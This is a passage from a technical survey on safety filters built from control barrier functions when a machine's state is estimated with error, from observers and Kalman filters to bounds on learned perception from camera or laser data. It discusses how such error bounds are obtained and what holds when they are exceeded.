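They next simulated a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane past a round obstacle. Its position readings could be wrong by 5 centimetres and its pitch readings by 5 degrees, and disturbances could accelerate it by up to 2 m/s². The observer was a deterministic extended Kalman filter, which linearises the model around the current estimate and treats the noise as bounded. It surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid whose scale r follows

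ṙ = −θr + w,

where θ is a decay rate that the designer chooses and w is the combined effect of the noise and disturbance bounds. This has the same form as the equation for the robot's error bound. The ordinary filter let the quadrotor hit the obstacle, and the second design steered it clear.

The last test used a real Crazyflie quadcopter commanded to fly a figure of eight that crossed a physical barrier. With the ordinary filter, the quadcopter slowed down but still crashed into the barrier. With the second design, it stayed clear. Agrawal and Panagou report one trajectory for each filter. They also took the bound in this test from the 99.8 percent confidence interval of an extended Kalman filter, not from an error equation. Their theorem does not strictly cover the flight, because they assumed that the true state was always within that interval.

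### Estimating only what the constraint uses

A bound on the whole state can be larger than the filter needs. Take a robot on the track whose input u is its acceleration, with position p and speed s. The distance to the wall is h = 2 − p, and ḣ = −s does not contain the input. A high-order control barrier function deals with this by applying the barrier condition twice, first to h and then to ḣ + α₁h. With α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 4, the result is

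−8p − 6s + 16 − u ≥ 0.

The filter needs only the number z = −8p − 6s. If the estimated position is 0.3 metres too low and the estimated speed 0.4 m/s too high, the state error has size 0.5, but the two errors cancel exactly in z.

Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, build filters for linear systems on this idea. A functional observer estimates z directly, without reconstructing x. An estimate ẑ that is too low only makes the filter more cautious, so the designer needs a bound in one direction, ẑ − z ≤ ρ(t). In the general constraint z + Du + b ≥ 0, the filter replaces z with its estimate and subtracts the bound:

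ẑ + Du + b ≥ ρ(t).

Since z is at least ẑ − ρ(t), any command that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the original one. The safety theorem follows from this. If the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz, the system stays in the part of C where both stages of the barrier condition hold.

Mousavi and colleagues also show how to calculate ρ(t) from an ellipsoid that contains the observer's initial error. The advantage of their formula is that it ignores errors that do not affect z. It bounds the error equally in both directions, so it does not benefit from the requirement being one-sided.

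This approach can work even when no observer could recover the full state. Suppose part of the state never affects the measurements and contributes a multiple of e^(−1.39t) to h. If the designer chooses α₁ = 1.39, this contribution cancels in ḣ + α₁h, and the constraint no longer depends on the hidden part. With other values of α₁ and α₂, the contribution remains in z, and the estimation error lasts until it decays. Mousavi and colleagues prove that observers of this type can achieve any decay rate slower than that of the slowest remaining hidden part, and that none can guarantee a rate faster than that part's. If a hidden part that affects h does not decay at all, the error in ẑ need not decay either.

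They tested the theory on a linear model of an aircraft's roll and yaw, with sensors chosen so that one part of the state was hidden. The filter had to keep the sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's heading and its direction of motion, within 0.25 degrees. Without a filter, it peaked at about 1.45 degrees. With rates of 2 and 4, the filter needed an observer with one internal variable, whose error could decay no faster than e^(−1.39t). With rates of 1.39 and 4, it could calculate z from the current measurements and needed no observer dynamics. Both versions kept the sideslip within the limit.

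The simulation had no noise or disturbances, so the error bound could decay to zero. The second version also depends on the hidden decay rate being exactly as modelled. If the real rate were 1.5 instead of 1.39, part of the hidden contribution would remain in z, and no bound would account for it.

### Carrying the error along a rescue path

Neither of these methods proves that a safe command exists within the machine's input limits. The output-feedback backup filter does, by surrounding a predicted rescue path with a tube. Its central difficulty is that a real rescue would use estimates from future measurements, which nobody can predict. Van Wijk and colleagues avoid this by considering a rescue whose commands come from the simulated estimate alone. The simulated machine and the real one then receive the same commands, and only the initial error separates their paths. For a linear system,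 the tube's radius after τ seconds is

r(τ) = ε(t)‖e^(Aτ)‖,

whatever the commands are. At the end of the cart's two-second prediction, the radius is 2.41 times the current error bound. It is therefore 0.48 at the start of the run, but only about 0.10 once the observer has settled. The filter becomes less cautious as measurements accumulate.

The simulated path must satisfy

h(φ̂_τ) ≥ μ(τ) for all τ from 0 to T, and h_B(φ̂_T) ≥ μ_B,

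where φ̂_τ is the predicted estimate, and μ(τ) and μ_B are the largest amounts by which h and h_B can fall within the tube. If these conditions hold, the real machine would reach the backup set safely. From then on, the backup controller acts on live estimates. An error of up to ε_B in those estimates has the same effect as a disturbance of up to 𝔏_k‖g‖ε_B, where 𝔏_k is the controller's Lipschitz constant, and the controller must keep the machine in the backup set despite it. For the cart, ε_B is 0.15 and the equivalent disturbance is an acceleration of about 0.31, compared with an input limit of 2.

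Van Wijk and colleagues prove that whenever the estimate satisfies the path conditions, the backup controller can keep the true state in C without exceeding the input limits. Their filter applies a barrier condition to each path condition, with extra terms for the changing tube and the observer's corrections. A second theorem shows that any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies these constraints keeps the true state safe. They also derive a tube that includes future corrections as a disturbance of limited size. This tube can be narrower when the backup controller draws neighbouring paths together.

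In both simulations, the optimisation always had a solution, so the filter never had to switch to the backup controller. The cart simulation leaves out one of the terms for the changing tube for simplicity, so the second theorem does not strictly apply to it.

The spacecraft simulation has a larger gap, because van Wijk and colleagues assumed its error bound instead of deriving it. The bound starts at 0.02 rad/s and decays to 0.003 rad/s, while the gyroscope noise may be as large as 0.01 rad/s. A steady gyroscope offset of 0.01 rad/s would be within the noise limit but would eventually shift the estimate by about the same amount, more than three times the bound's final value. The simulation shows that the filter works when the error stays within the bound, but this observer does not guarantee that it will for all permitted noise.

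### Why a Kalman filter's covariance is not a hard bound

Most practical systems use some form of Kalman filter, which calculates its gains from the noise statistics. It also calculates a covariance matrix with each estimate, which describes the expected size of the errors and how they are related. If the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the error in each state variable has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. No finite ε is certain to contain such an error, but the chance of exceeding it falls quickly as ε grows, from 0.27 percent at three standard deviations to about two in a billion at six.

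A designer who cuts off the distribution at some ε can therefore guarantee safety only with some probability, and that probability has to cover the whole run. The 99.8 percent interval in the Crazyflie test corresponds to 3.1 standard deviations for a single variable at a single instant. A one-minute flight with 100 updates a second has 6,000 updates. If the designer accepts a 1 percent chance that the error exceeds ε at one or more of them, it is enough to limit the risk at each update to 1.7 in a million, because the total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks, even if the errors are correlated. This requires an ε of 4.8 standard deviations. A ten-hour run with the same update rate and total risk requires 5.9.

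If the noise is Gaussian, covering a long run therefore takes only a slightly larger multiple of the standard deviation. But this calculation depends on the far tails of the distribution, and many sensors produce large outliers much more often than they would if their noise were Gaussian. No multiple is enough for a run with no end, because persistent Gaussian noise eventually pushes the error past any fixed value.

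### Barrier functions for random noise

Stochastic barrier functions account for Gaussian noise directly. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) extends a method Clark first presented in 2019. The designer chooses a radius ε so that the error of an extended Kalman filter stays within ε with probability 1 − p. The controller then keeps the estimate in a smaller safe set that allows for errors up to ε. If the estimate always stays in that set, the true state is safe with probability at least 1 − p.

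Clark gave two versions of the condition meant to keep the estimate in the smaller set, and one of them is wrong. The wrong version requires the average rate of change of h to be at least −h, as in an ordinary barrier condition. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a particle moves purely at random. If h is the particle's position, its average rate of change is zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h is positive, but the particle is certain to cross zero eventually.

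The other version, for which So and colleagues give a new proof, uses a function that grows to infinity at the boundary. It requires an average push away from the boundary of roughly the variance of the random motion per second divided by h. If a robot's random motion has a variance of 0.01 m² per second, the push must be about 1 m/s at 1 centimetre from the boundary and 10 m/s at 1 millimetre. A machine with input limits cannot supply this push all the way to the boundary.

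The bound on the estimation error also needs correcting, because Clark states it for all future time and it cannot hold that long under persistent Gaussian noise. For linear systems he gives the radius √(nλ/p), where n is the number of state variables and λ is the largest variance of the error in any direction. Chebyshev's inequality gives this radius for a single instant. For one variable and p = 1 percent, the radius is ten standard deviations, which a Gaussian error is extremely unlikely to reach in any realistic run.

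Later methods limit the claim to a finite run. In *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) prove for linear systems that the risk over a run is at most the probability that the estimate ever leaves the smaller safe set plus the probability that the estimation error ever exceeds ε. Their bound on the first probability can grow quickly with the length of the run. If the guaranteed probability of staying inside the smaller set is multiplied by 0.999 at each step and the estimate starts with the largest possible margin, the guarantee is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000.

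*Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) divides the risk in a similar way and lets the designer choose the threshold between its two parts. A higher threshold makes a dangerous estimation error less likely but makes the estimated margin more likely to fall below the threshold. The paper's guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. Some probabilistic methods still need a hard bound. The guarantees in *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) hold for extended Kalman filters only on the assumption that the estimation error is bounded.

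### What every observer bound assumes

An observer's error bound is only as reliable as the model behind it. The methods with hard bounds differ in what their models include:

| Method | Model | Measurement noise | Disturbances | Proves that a command exists within input limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-to-state stable observer | Nonlinear | Bounded | Bounded | No |
| Bounded-error observer | Nonlinear | Bounded | Bounded | No |
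| Functional observer | Linear | None | None | No |
| Output-feedback backup filter | Nonlinear | Bounded | None | Yes |

All of them need a correct bound on the initial error. For the robot on the track, the effect of getting this bound wrong fades with time. If the initial error is 1 metre instead of 0.4, the excess over the calculated bound shrinks to 1 centimetre in about two seconds, although the robot may be unsafe in the meantime. Underestimating noise or disturbances affects the error for as long as they exceed their assumed limits. If a slope pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.2 m/s instead of the assumed maximum of 0.1, the long-run error can reach 0.15 metres while the calculated bound remains at 0.10. The estimate is then too low, which is dangerous because the robot is closer to the wall than estimated.

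The observer must also be given the command the machine actually carries out, since a motor that delivers less than the commanded speed acts like an extra disturbance. Measurements must keep arriving, because nothing corrects the robot's estimate during a sensor outage, and its error can grow by 0.1 metres every second. A three-second outage would bring the possible error back up from 0.1 to 0.4 metres. For nonlinear machines, the bound usually depends on Lipschitz constants or on a linearised model that is accurate only near the true state. Clark notes that his result for the extended Kalman filter requires small noise and may not apply to highly nonlinear systems.

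To set the noise bound v̄ for a wheel encoder or a gyroscope, an engineer can start from the manufacturer's specification. A neural network that estimates position from camera images has no such specification, so its error bound has to come from data. Conformal prediction, for instance, sets the bound from the network's errors on a separate set of examples.

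## Where does the bound come from when a learned model reads the state from images?

A neural network that estimates position from camera images is usually evaluated by its average error on images kept out of training. The measurement-robust filter instead needs an ε at least as large as the error at every state the machine reaches, because its proof relies on the estimate staying within ε of the true state at every instant.

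A small average error can hide the errors that matter most. If a network for the robot on the track is wrong by 2 centimetres on 990 of 1,000 test images and by 1 metre on the other ten, its average error is about 3 centimetres, but even a filter with ε = 0.3 metres has no guarantee on those ten images. A single bad image would do little harm, because at 15 images a second the robot moves at most 7 centimetres before the next one. But a trained network is a fixed function, and similar images tend to produce similar errors. If all ten images show the last stretch of track before the wall, the filter receives wrong readings throughout that stretch on every run.

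Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning theory mostly analyses average errors, and they leave pointwise bounds for models such as neural networks to future work. For their analysis, they use a simplified bound that depends on how densely the training data cover the states.

### A bound from the density of the training data

The bound on the error at a state x is

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√N.

Here γ is a distance the designer chooses (not the rate constant in α(h) = γh), and N is the number of training images taken from states within γ of x. The formula comes from a simple estimator that averages the states recorded with all the training images similar to the new one.

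The term Lγ accounts for those images coming from slightly different states. L is the product of two Lipschitz constants, one for how quickly the image changes with the state and one for how quickly the state changes with the image. L is at least 1, and it is large if images from distant states can look alike. The term σ/√N comes from noise in the recorded states, which partly averages out as N grows. The constant σ increases with this noise, the number of state variables and the confidence the designer wants.

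Suppose an engineer photographs the 2-metre track every 2 millimetres, which gives 1,000 images, and records each position with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres. If the bound may fail with a probability of 1 percent, σ is about 0.28. With L = 1.5 and γ = 2 centimetres, Lγ is 3 centimetres everywhere, and the rest depends on the number of images nearby:

| Training images within 2 cm | Error bound |
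|---|---|
| 50 | 7 cm |
| 20 | 9 cm |
| 4 | 17 cm |
| 1 | 31 cm |
| 0 | none |

With even spacing, N is 20 and the bound is 9 centimetres. If the engineer skips a stretch of track, N falls to zero there and the formula gives no bound.

A designer can also use the formula in reverse to decide how many images to collect. Every state has a feasibility threshold, the error size below which the filter is certain to have a command. In this example, a threshold of 10 centimetres requires more than 16 training images within 2 centimetres of the state, and a threshold of 5 centimetres requires more than 196. Dean and colleagues therefore recommend collecting the most images where the threshold is lowest. The number of images needed grows quickly with the dimension of the state. With four state variables, halving γ requires 16 times as many images to keep N the same.

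### Why a bound at one state does not cover every state

The 1 percent chance of failure in this example applies to one state, fixed in advance. Failures come from noise in the recorded positions, and different states depend on different recordings. A robot driving to the wall passes through 50 separate stretches of track, each 4 centimetres long, that share no training images. If the bound at the middle of each stretch fails independently with a probability of 1 percent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent.

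Such a failure would also be permanent, because the engineer records the training positions only once. If the recordings in one stretch are poor, the estimate there is wrong on every run.

If the designer allows each of the 50 bounds a failure probability of only 0.02 percent, the probability that any of them fails is at most 1 percent, and the bound rises from 9 to about 11 centimetres. This still covers only the 50 chosen states. Extending it to the states between them requires showing how much the error can change over a short distance, and Dean and colleagues call the extension "nontrivial". *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2021) proves a bound that holds at all states at once for this kind of regression, provided that the training data are dense. Its sampling scheme uses only trajectories that the system can follow.

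### Two tests on a simulated Segway

Dean and colleagues ran their measurement-robust filter in both Segway simulations where the standard filter had failed. In the one with a constant pitch offset of 0.2, they set ε = 0.2, and the filter kept the Segway in the safe set from the same starting point. Because the offset was constant and equal to ε, the theorem's assumption about the error held by construction.

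The other test used a learned model, a kernel ridge regression that estimated the Segway's position and pitch angle from each image. A virtual camera with a fixed viewpoint took 15 images a second. The regression predicts from a new image's similarity to every training image. The researchers trained it on 800 labelled images from a grid of positions and pitch angles, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the labels. They chose the model's settings to minimise its average error on a random fifth of the images. They again set ε = 0.2, and the measurement-robust filter again kept the Segway in the safe set.

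The largest estimation error was 0.183 in the run with the standard filter and 0.201 in the protected run. The second figure is slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem does not guarantee the safety of the protected run. The Segway stayed safe anyway, probably because other parts of the margin were larger than necessary.

Dean and colleagues point out that the model's errors stayed below the feasibility threshold. A slightly larger ε could therefore have covered the errors and still left the filter with a feasible command. The guarantee requires the ε in use to cover the errors. Raising it to 0.21 afterward would cover this run but not necessarily the next, because the largest error in one run is only a lower bound on the largest error that can occur. The density formula does not give the missing bound either, because it applies to a different kind of regression.

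### Conformal prediction at a grid of states

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a bound with a stated probability. It needs no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or the inner workings of the network. The designer chooses an acceptable failure probability p, measures n errors, and sorts them. The bound ε is the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − p)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the k-th smallest is at most p. For p = 1 percent and n = 99, the bound is the largest of the 99 errors. With fewer than 99 measurements, k is larger than n and the method returns an infinite bound.

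The exact statement is

Prob(‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − p,

where the probability covers the drawing of the calibration errors as well as the new one. A designer who has already collected 99 errors may have been unlucky. In about 14 percent of such calibrations, the true failure rate of the resulting bound is above 2 percent instead of the intended 1 percent.

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, combined this method with the measurement-robust condition. They place a grid over the workspace so that every state is within a distance s of a grid point. At each grid point, a simulator produces many noisy measurements of the same state, and conformal prediction gives a bound for that point. The final bound is

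ε = (largest bound at any grid point) + (𝔏_p 𝔏_q + 1)s,

where 𝔏_p and 𝔏_q are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the network. The added term allows for the distance between the true state and the nearest grid point.

This bound holds at each state in the workspace with probability 1 − p over the sensor noise, but that probability doesn't apply to all states at once. The proof compares a state and its nearest grid point under the same noise, so it assumes the noise has the same distribution at both. If the simulator differs from the real sensor, the probability applies only to the simulator. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests robust versions of the method for this case.

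Yang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated model racing car that drove along a corridor 1.5 metres wide and around a corner. A network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 laser distance readings with strongly skewed noise. With p = 25 percent, calibration on 12,500 data points gave a bound of 0.34. The filter used 0.35, which left 0.01 for the car's movement between updates. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe in 93 percent with the measurement-robust filter and 16 percent with the standard one.

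The theorem's guarantee is too weak to explain the 93 percent. It guarantees safety with probability 1 − p between one update and the next, so the guarantee over m updates is (1 − p)^m. At top speed, the car uses up an allowance of 0.01 metres in about 7 milliseconds, so a run takes more than 4,000 updates. With p = 25 percent, the guaranteed probability falls below 1 percent after 17 updates. Guaranteeing 90 percent for the whole run would require a p of about 0.0025 percent, and therefore about 40,000 calibration measurements at every grid point. The filter probably far outperformed its guarantee because the noise changed from one update to the next, and an excessive error that lasts 7 milliseconds barely moves the car.

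Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply conformal prediction to agents that choose from a finite list of actions. Their network returns a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and a safety shield uses this set to restrict the available actions. They demonstrate the method on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

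### Conformal prediction over whole runs

A designer can avoid the shrinking product by calibrating on complete runs. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) takes the largest error in each calibration run and applies conformal prediction to these maxima to get a bound. With probability at least 1 − p, the error in a new run stays below this bound at every sampling time. The errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method treats the whole run as one data point.

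The runs have to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable, but successive frames from one video usually are not, because the scene and the robot's position change steadily. The designer also needs to know the true state during calibration.

In their simulation, a vehicle in a plane had to pass between round obstacles using noisy position measurements. The estimator was a simple observer, but the calibration works the same way for a neural network. With p = 5 percent, they recorded the largest estimation error in each of 500 five-second runs and used the 476th smallest of these values, 0.0742, as the bound. The vehicle was safe in more than the guaranteed 95 percent of runs.

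This bound applies to the distribution of runs used for calibration, and the model permits disturbances that would exceed it. The simulated disturbance could accelerate the vehicle by up to 0.1 along each axis, but the calibration drew it at random, so most of its effect cancelled out. Because the observer never corrects its speed estimate, a steady acceleration of 0.1 in one direction, which is within the same limits, would produce a speed error of 0.5 after 5 seconds, nearly seven times the calibrated bound. An engineer who expects steady wind or a constant slope would have to include them in the calibration runs.

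### Verified bounds on a network's output

Neural network verification uses the network's weights, which conformal prediction does not, to calculate a range guaranteed to contain the output for every input in a given set. One common method bounds each nonlinear unit above and below by straight lines. For example, a rectified linear unit outputs max(0, z), so if its input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. Carrying these bounds through all the layers gives a lower and an upper bound on the final estimate.

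*GUARDIAN* (Rober et al.) uses this calculation to defend against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to mislead the network. It assumes that an attacker can change each pixel by at most a known amount, so the original image lies in a box around the received one. Verification gives the range of estimates that images in this box can produce, and the filter widens this range by the network's error on unaltered images.

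Suppose the network estimates that the robot is 1.2 metres along the track, and the verified range is 1.05 to 1.4 metres. If the network's own error is at most 0.1 metres, the true position is between 0.95 and 1.5 metres. The measurement-robust filter could use ε = 0.3 for this image and a smaller value for an image to which the network is less sensitive.

The calculation does not establish that the network is accurate. A network that always returned 1 metre would have a verified range of zero width, because no change to the image would alter its output, but it would be wrong almost everywhere. GUARDIAN therefore needs a separate bound on the network's own error, which Rober and colleagues assume has been supplied by calibration after training. The verified range covers every permitted change to the image at any state, but the error bound covers only the states for which that calibration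 is valid. Fog or fresh paint on the runway could change pixels by more than the assumed limit, and then neither would apply.

Verification is useful because it gives a bound that varies with the measurement. Rober and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has one state variable between −1 and 1 and a sensor whose sensitivity varies. A sensor error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one. A constant ε would have to be about 0.4, twenty times what is needed near the upper limit.

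The same effect appears when a network estimates position from distances to four landmarks. In simulation, the verified range was widest where most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, because the measurements there contain little information about movement across it. The attacks also caused the largest errors there. The filter became more cautious in those areas. For two arrangements of the landmarks, it kept every trajectory safe, while a standard filter did not.

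In the most realistic test of GUARDIAN, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s in a flight simulator while a network estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but the aircraft stayed on with GUARDIAN. All 100,000 trajectories generated to be consistent with the possible states at each step also stayed on the runway. For a few metres the set of possible states extended past the edge, but the filter commanded a full turn inwards, which was the safe direction for every state in the set. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, and larger images and networks would take longer.

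In their later work on learned margins, Rober and colleagues still take the error bound as a known input and name verification as one way to obtain it.

### Measuring errors against another sensor

A simpler approach is to run the network alongside a more accurate sensor and record the differences. Cosner and colleagues did this with motion capture when they chose a bound of 0.4 metres for their hardware Segway. The bound must also include the reference sensor's own error. If the largest recorded difference is 0.15 metres and the reference may be wrong by 0.05 metres, the true error may have been as large as 0.2 metres.

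These measurements cover only the tested states and conditions, and can bound the error in new ones only with a further assumption. If the tests are exchangeable with future use, the largest of 99 recorded errors is the conformal bound for p = 1 percent. If the designer knows how quickly the error can change with the state, tests on a dense grid can also bound the error at states between the grid points.

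Outdoors there is often no better sensor to compare with. *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision* (Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) estimates a stereo camera's uncertainty without ground-truth data by comparing its two views of the same scene. On a four-legged robot, filters without this estimate violated safety. With an estimate trained in advance, the robot stayed safe but was too cautious, and further training during operation made it less so. The experiments covered a variety of environments, but they do not provide a bound for new ones. An error that affects both views in the same way, such as one caused by a reflective floor, might also go undetected.

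### The filter changes which states the machine visits

The two Segway runs with the learned model started from the same state and used the same kernel ridge regression, but the largest error was 0.183 under the standard filter and 0.201 under the measurement-robust filter. The filters sent the Segway through different states, and the regression was less accurate in some of them. An engineer who had set ε = 0.19 based on the errors under the standard filter would have chosen too small a bound for the measurement-robust filter.

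This can make the robot on the track hit the wall. Suppose its camera reads 5 centimetres too low up to 1.5 metres, and the error then grows steadily to 40 centimetres at the wall, because the wall fills more and more of the image. An engineer calibrates the camera while a cautious driver keeps the robot below 1.2 metres, and finds that the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. With ε = 0.05, the filter then lets the robot go much closer to the wall than the driver did. At the wall, which is at 2 metres, the camera reads 1.6, so the filter still allows the robot to move forward at 2 − 1.6 − 0.05 = 0.35 m/s.

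Measuring the errors under the filter may not solve the problem. If the engineer starts with ε = 0.5, the robot stops at 1.67 metres and the largest error is 0.17. Using 0.17 as the new ε would send the robot into the wall at 0.23 m/s. Only ε = 0.4 is consistent with the errors it produces. The engineer could find this value by repeating the calibration, but one of the runs would end in a collision, so this is a procedure for simulation.

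Bounds differ in how much they depend on the controller behind the calibration data:

| Source of the bound | What it covers | Depends on the controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Data density | Any one state with enough training images nearby | No |
| Conformal prediction on a grid | Any one state in the workspace, with a set probability | No |
| Conformal prediction on whole runs | New runs from the same distribution | Yes |
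| Network verification | All permitted changes to an image | Only through the network's own error |
| Comparison with another sensor | The tested states | Yes, if the tests were ordinary runs |

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies this dependence. The robot used a pre-trained network to draw boxes around chairs and a planner to find a path between the chairs. Conformal prediction determined how much to enlarge the boxes. The paper points out that enlarging them changes the robot's path and therefore its views of the chairs, which invalidates a calibration based on the earlier views.

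They solve this by calibrating on the worst view. For each calibration room, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover all the chairs from every viewpoint in a fixed set that any planner could use. Conformal prediction over rooms then gives an enlargement that is large enough for a new room with the chosen probability, whichever path the robot takes between those viewpoints. With an allowed failure rate of 15 percent, this method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres, while calibrating on the average over rooms and viewpoints enlarged them by 0.02 metres.

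They then tested both on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. With the worst-view calibration, the robot was safe in 90 percent of trials. With the averaged calibration, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. In simulation, the averaged calibration exceeded its allowed rate of such mistakes at every setting tried.

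The change in path explains only part of this difference. Calibration averaged over viewpoints permits some bad views even if the path stays the same, and a robot that looks at the chairs many times is likely to encounter one. A further simulation isolates the effect better. As the shift between the calibration views and the views during operation increased, collisions became more frequent with averaged calibration but not with worst-view calibration.

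*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same circular dependence can make a barrier-function filter fail entirely. The paper considers uncertainty in the model of the machine rather than in the measurements. In its example, the state x must stay above zero, the filter's model is ẋ = u, and the true motion is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so a positive command decreases x instead of increasing it. The calibration controller always sends a negative command, which moves the system away from the boundary, so every calibration run is safe. Conformal prediction gives some margin r for the model error in these runs. At x = 0 the filter then requires u ≥ r, and the true system leaves the safe set at a speed of at least r, so a larger margin only makes it leave faster. The model error there is 2u, at least twice the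 margin.

Repeated calibration can work when the errors depend only weakly on the controller. Jahanshahi and Chen calibrate with the filter they later use, and repeat the process until the bound stops changing. In their simulation this procedure makes no difference, because the commands cancel out of the equation for the observer's error. A network's error generally depends on the state, so the commands would not cancel.

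Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how much the filter may change between calibrations. They calculate how far a change in the margin can alter the trajectory, and therefore how much the error can grow. They add this growth to the calibrated bound before using the new filter. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses a similar rule for planning around other agents that react to the robot. Applying the rule to a camera would require a limit on how quickly the network's error can grow as the robot moves into states it did not visit during calibration. For the robot on the track, that limit is 0.7 metres of error per metre travelled, but runs that end at 1.2 metres do not show it.

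## What is still guaranteed when the true error exceeds the bound?

The measurement-robust theorem covers only errors up to ε. When δ is greater than ε, it therefore predicts neither safety nor failure.

For the robot on the track with ε = 0.4 metres, the effect of a 0.7-metre error depends on its direction and where it occurs. If the reading is always too high, the robot stops at 0.9 metres, far short of the wall. If it is always too low, the filter enforces u ≤ 2.3 − x, and the robot hits the wall after 2.5 seconds at 0.3 m/s. If the reading is 0.7 metres too low only during the first metre, the error does no harm, because even a filter with perfect information would allow full speed there. The simulated Segway with the learned camera model also stayed safe, although its error slightly exceeded the assumed bound.

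### How far can a breach carry the system?

Further assumptions give a limit on the damage. The following calculation does not appear in the paper by Dean and colleagues, but it uses the inequalities in their proof. They bound the difference between the constraint at the true state and at the estimate, and this bound holds for an error of any size as long as the Lipschitz constants remain valid:

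c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − δ(𝔏_Lfh + 𝔏_αh + 𝔏_Lgh‖u‖).

The filter ensures that c(x̂, u) is at least ε times the same bracket. Combining the two gives

ḣ ≥ −α(h) − (δ − ε)(𝔏_Lfh + 𝔏_αh + 𝔏_Lgh‖u‖).

The filter's margin absorbs the first ε of the error, and only the excess δ − ε counts against safety.

Suppose that no command is larger than ū, and write K for the value of the bracket when ‖u‖ = ū. Let ξ be the positive number for which α(−ξ) = −(δ − ε)K. When h has fallen to −ξ, the right-hand side is at least zero, so h cannot fall any further. A system that starts in C therefore stays in the inflated safe set, where h is at least −ξ. If α(h) = γh, then

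ξ = (δ − ε)K/γ.

For the robot, K and γ are both 1, so ξ = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 metres. If nothing blocked its way, the robot would approach 2.3 metres, which is the edge of the inflated set.

A short breach does less damage. With α(h) = γh, the inequality has the solution

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) − ξ(1 − e^(−γt)).

If the robot is 20 centimetres from the limit when a half-second breach of this size begins, it stays safe. If it is already at the limit, it can go at most 12 centimetres past it. Once the error is back within ε, the barrier condition drives the robot back.

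*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of the same form for disturbances to the machine's motion instead of errors in its estimate. The filter assumes a bound on the disturbance, and the size of the inflated set depends on how far the true bound exceeds the assumed one. In the paper's simulation, a changing horizontal force pushed an inverted pendulum, and the safe set was an ellipse of angles and angular speeds. A filter designed for half the true disturbance let the pendulum leave the ellipse, but with the paper's numbers, the formula guarantees that it stays within an ellipse about 29 percent larger in every direction. A filter designed for twice the true disturbance kept the pendulum in a smaller part of the safe set than necessary.

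### What the calculation assumes

The limit on commands helps to bound the shortfall whenever L_g h varies with the state, because the shortfall then grows with the size of the command. But it can also leave the filter without a solution. Suppose the robot has reached 2.3 metres and the error changes from 0.7 metres too low to 0.7 metres too high. The estimate is now 3 metres, and the filter requires the robot to reverse at 1.4 m/s or more. If its top speed is 1 m/s, no command satisfies the constraint, although reversing at full speed would be the right response. The definition of an MR-CBF allows this, because it requires a solution only for estimates that safe states can produce with errors up to ε.

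The Lipschitz constants must also hold at the unsafe states in the inflated set and at all estimates those states can produce. For the robot near the post, the Lipschitz constant of L_g h was 2.5 per metre with ε = 0.1 metres. An error of 0.2 metres can put the estimate deeper inside the post, where the constant is 3.3 per metre. At 1 m/s with α(h) = h, the shortfall for a robot at the surface is then up to 0.52 m/s, instead of the 0.35 m/s that the formula gives with the old constant.

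### When the breach is not contained

The scalar system that illustrated the filter's feasibility problem also shows what happens when the constants do not hold outside C. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) started this system at x = 1.3, just outside the safe interval from −1 to 1, with a constant error in the estimate. They compared two controllers, each of which sends the smallest command that satisfies its constraint. The state grew without limit under the measurement-robust constraint once the error was large enough, but it stayed bounded under a robust control barrier function (R-CBF), whose margin grows with the size of the control term.

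At large x, the drift pushes the state outwards at a speed of about x³ and the input is multiplied by about x², so the command must be about x to cancel the drift. If the reading is too low by δ, the command is about x − δ, which leaves an outward speed of about δx². The measurement-robust margin reduces this speed by only about 2ε, however large x becomes.

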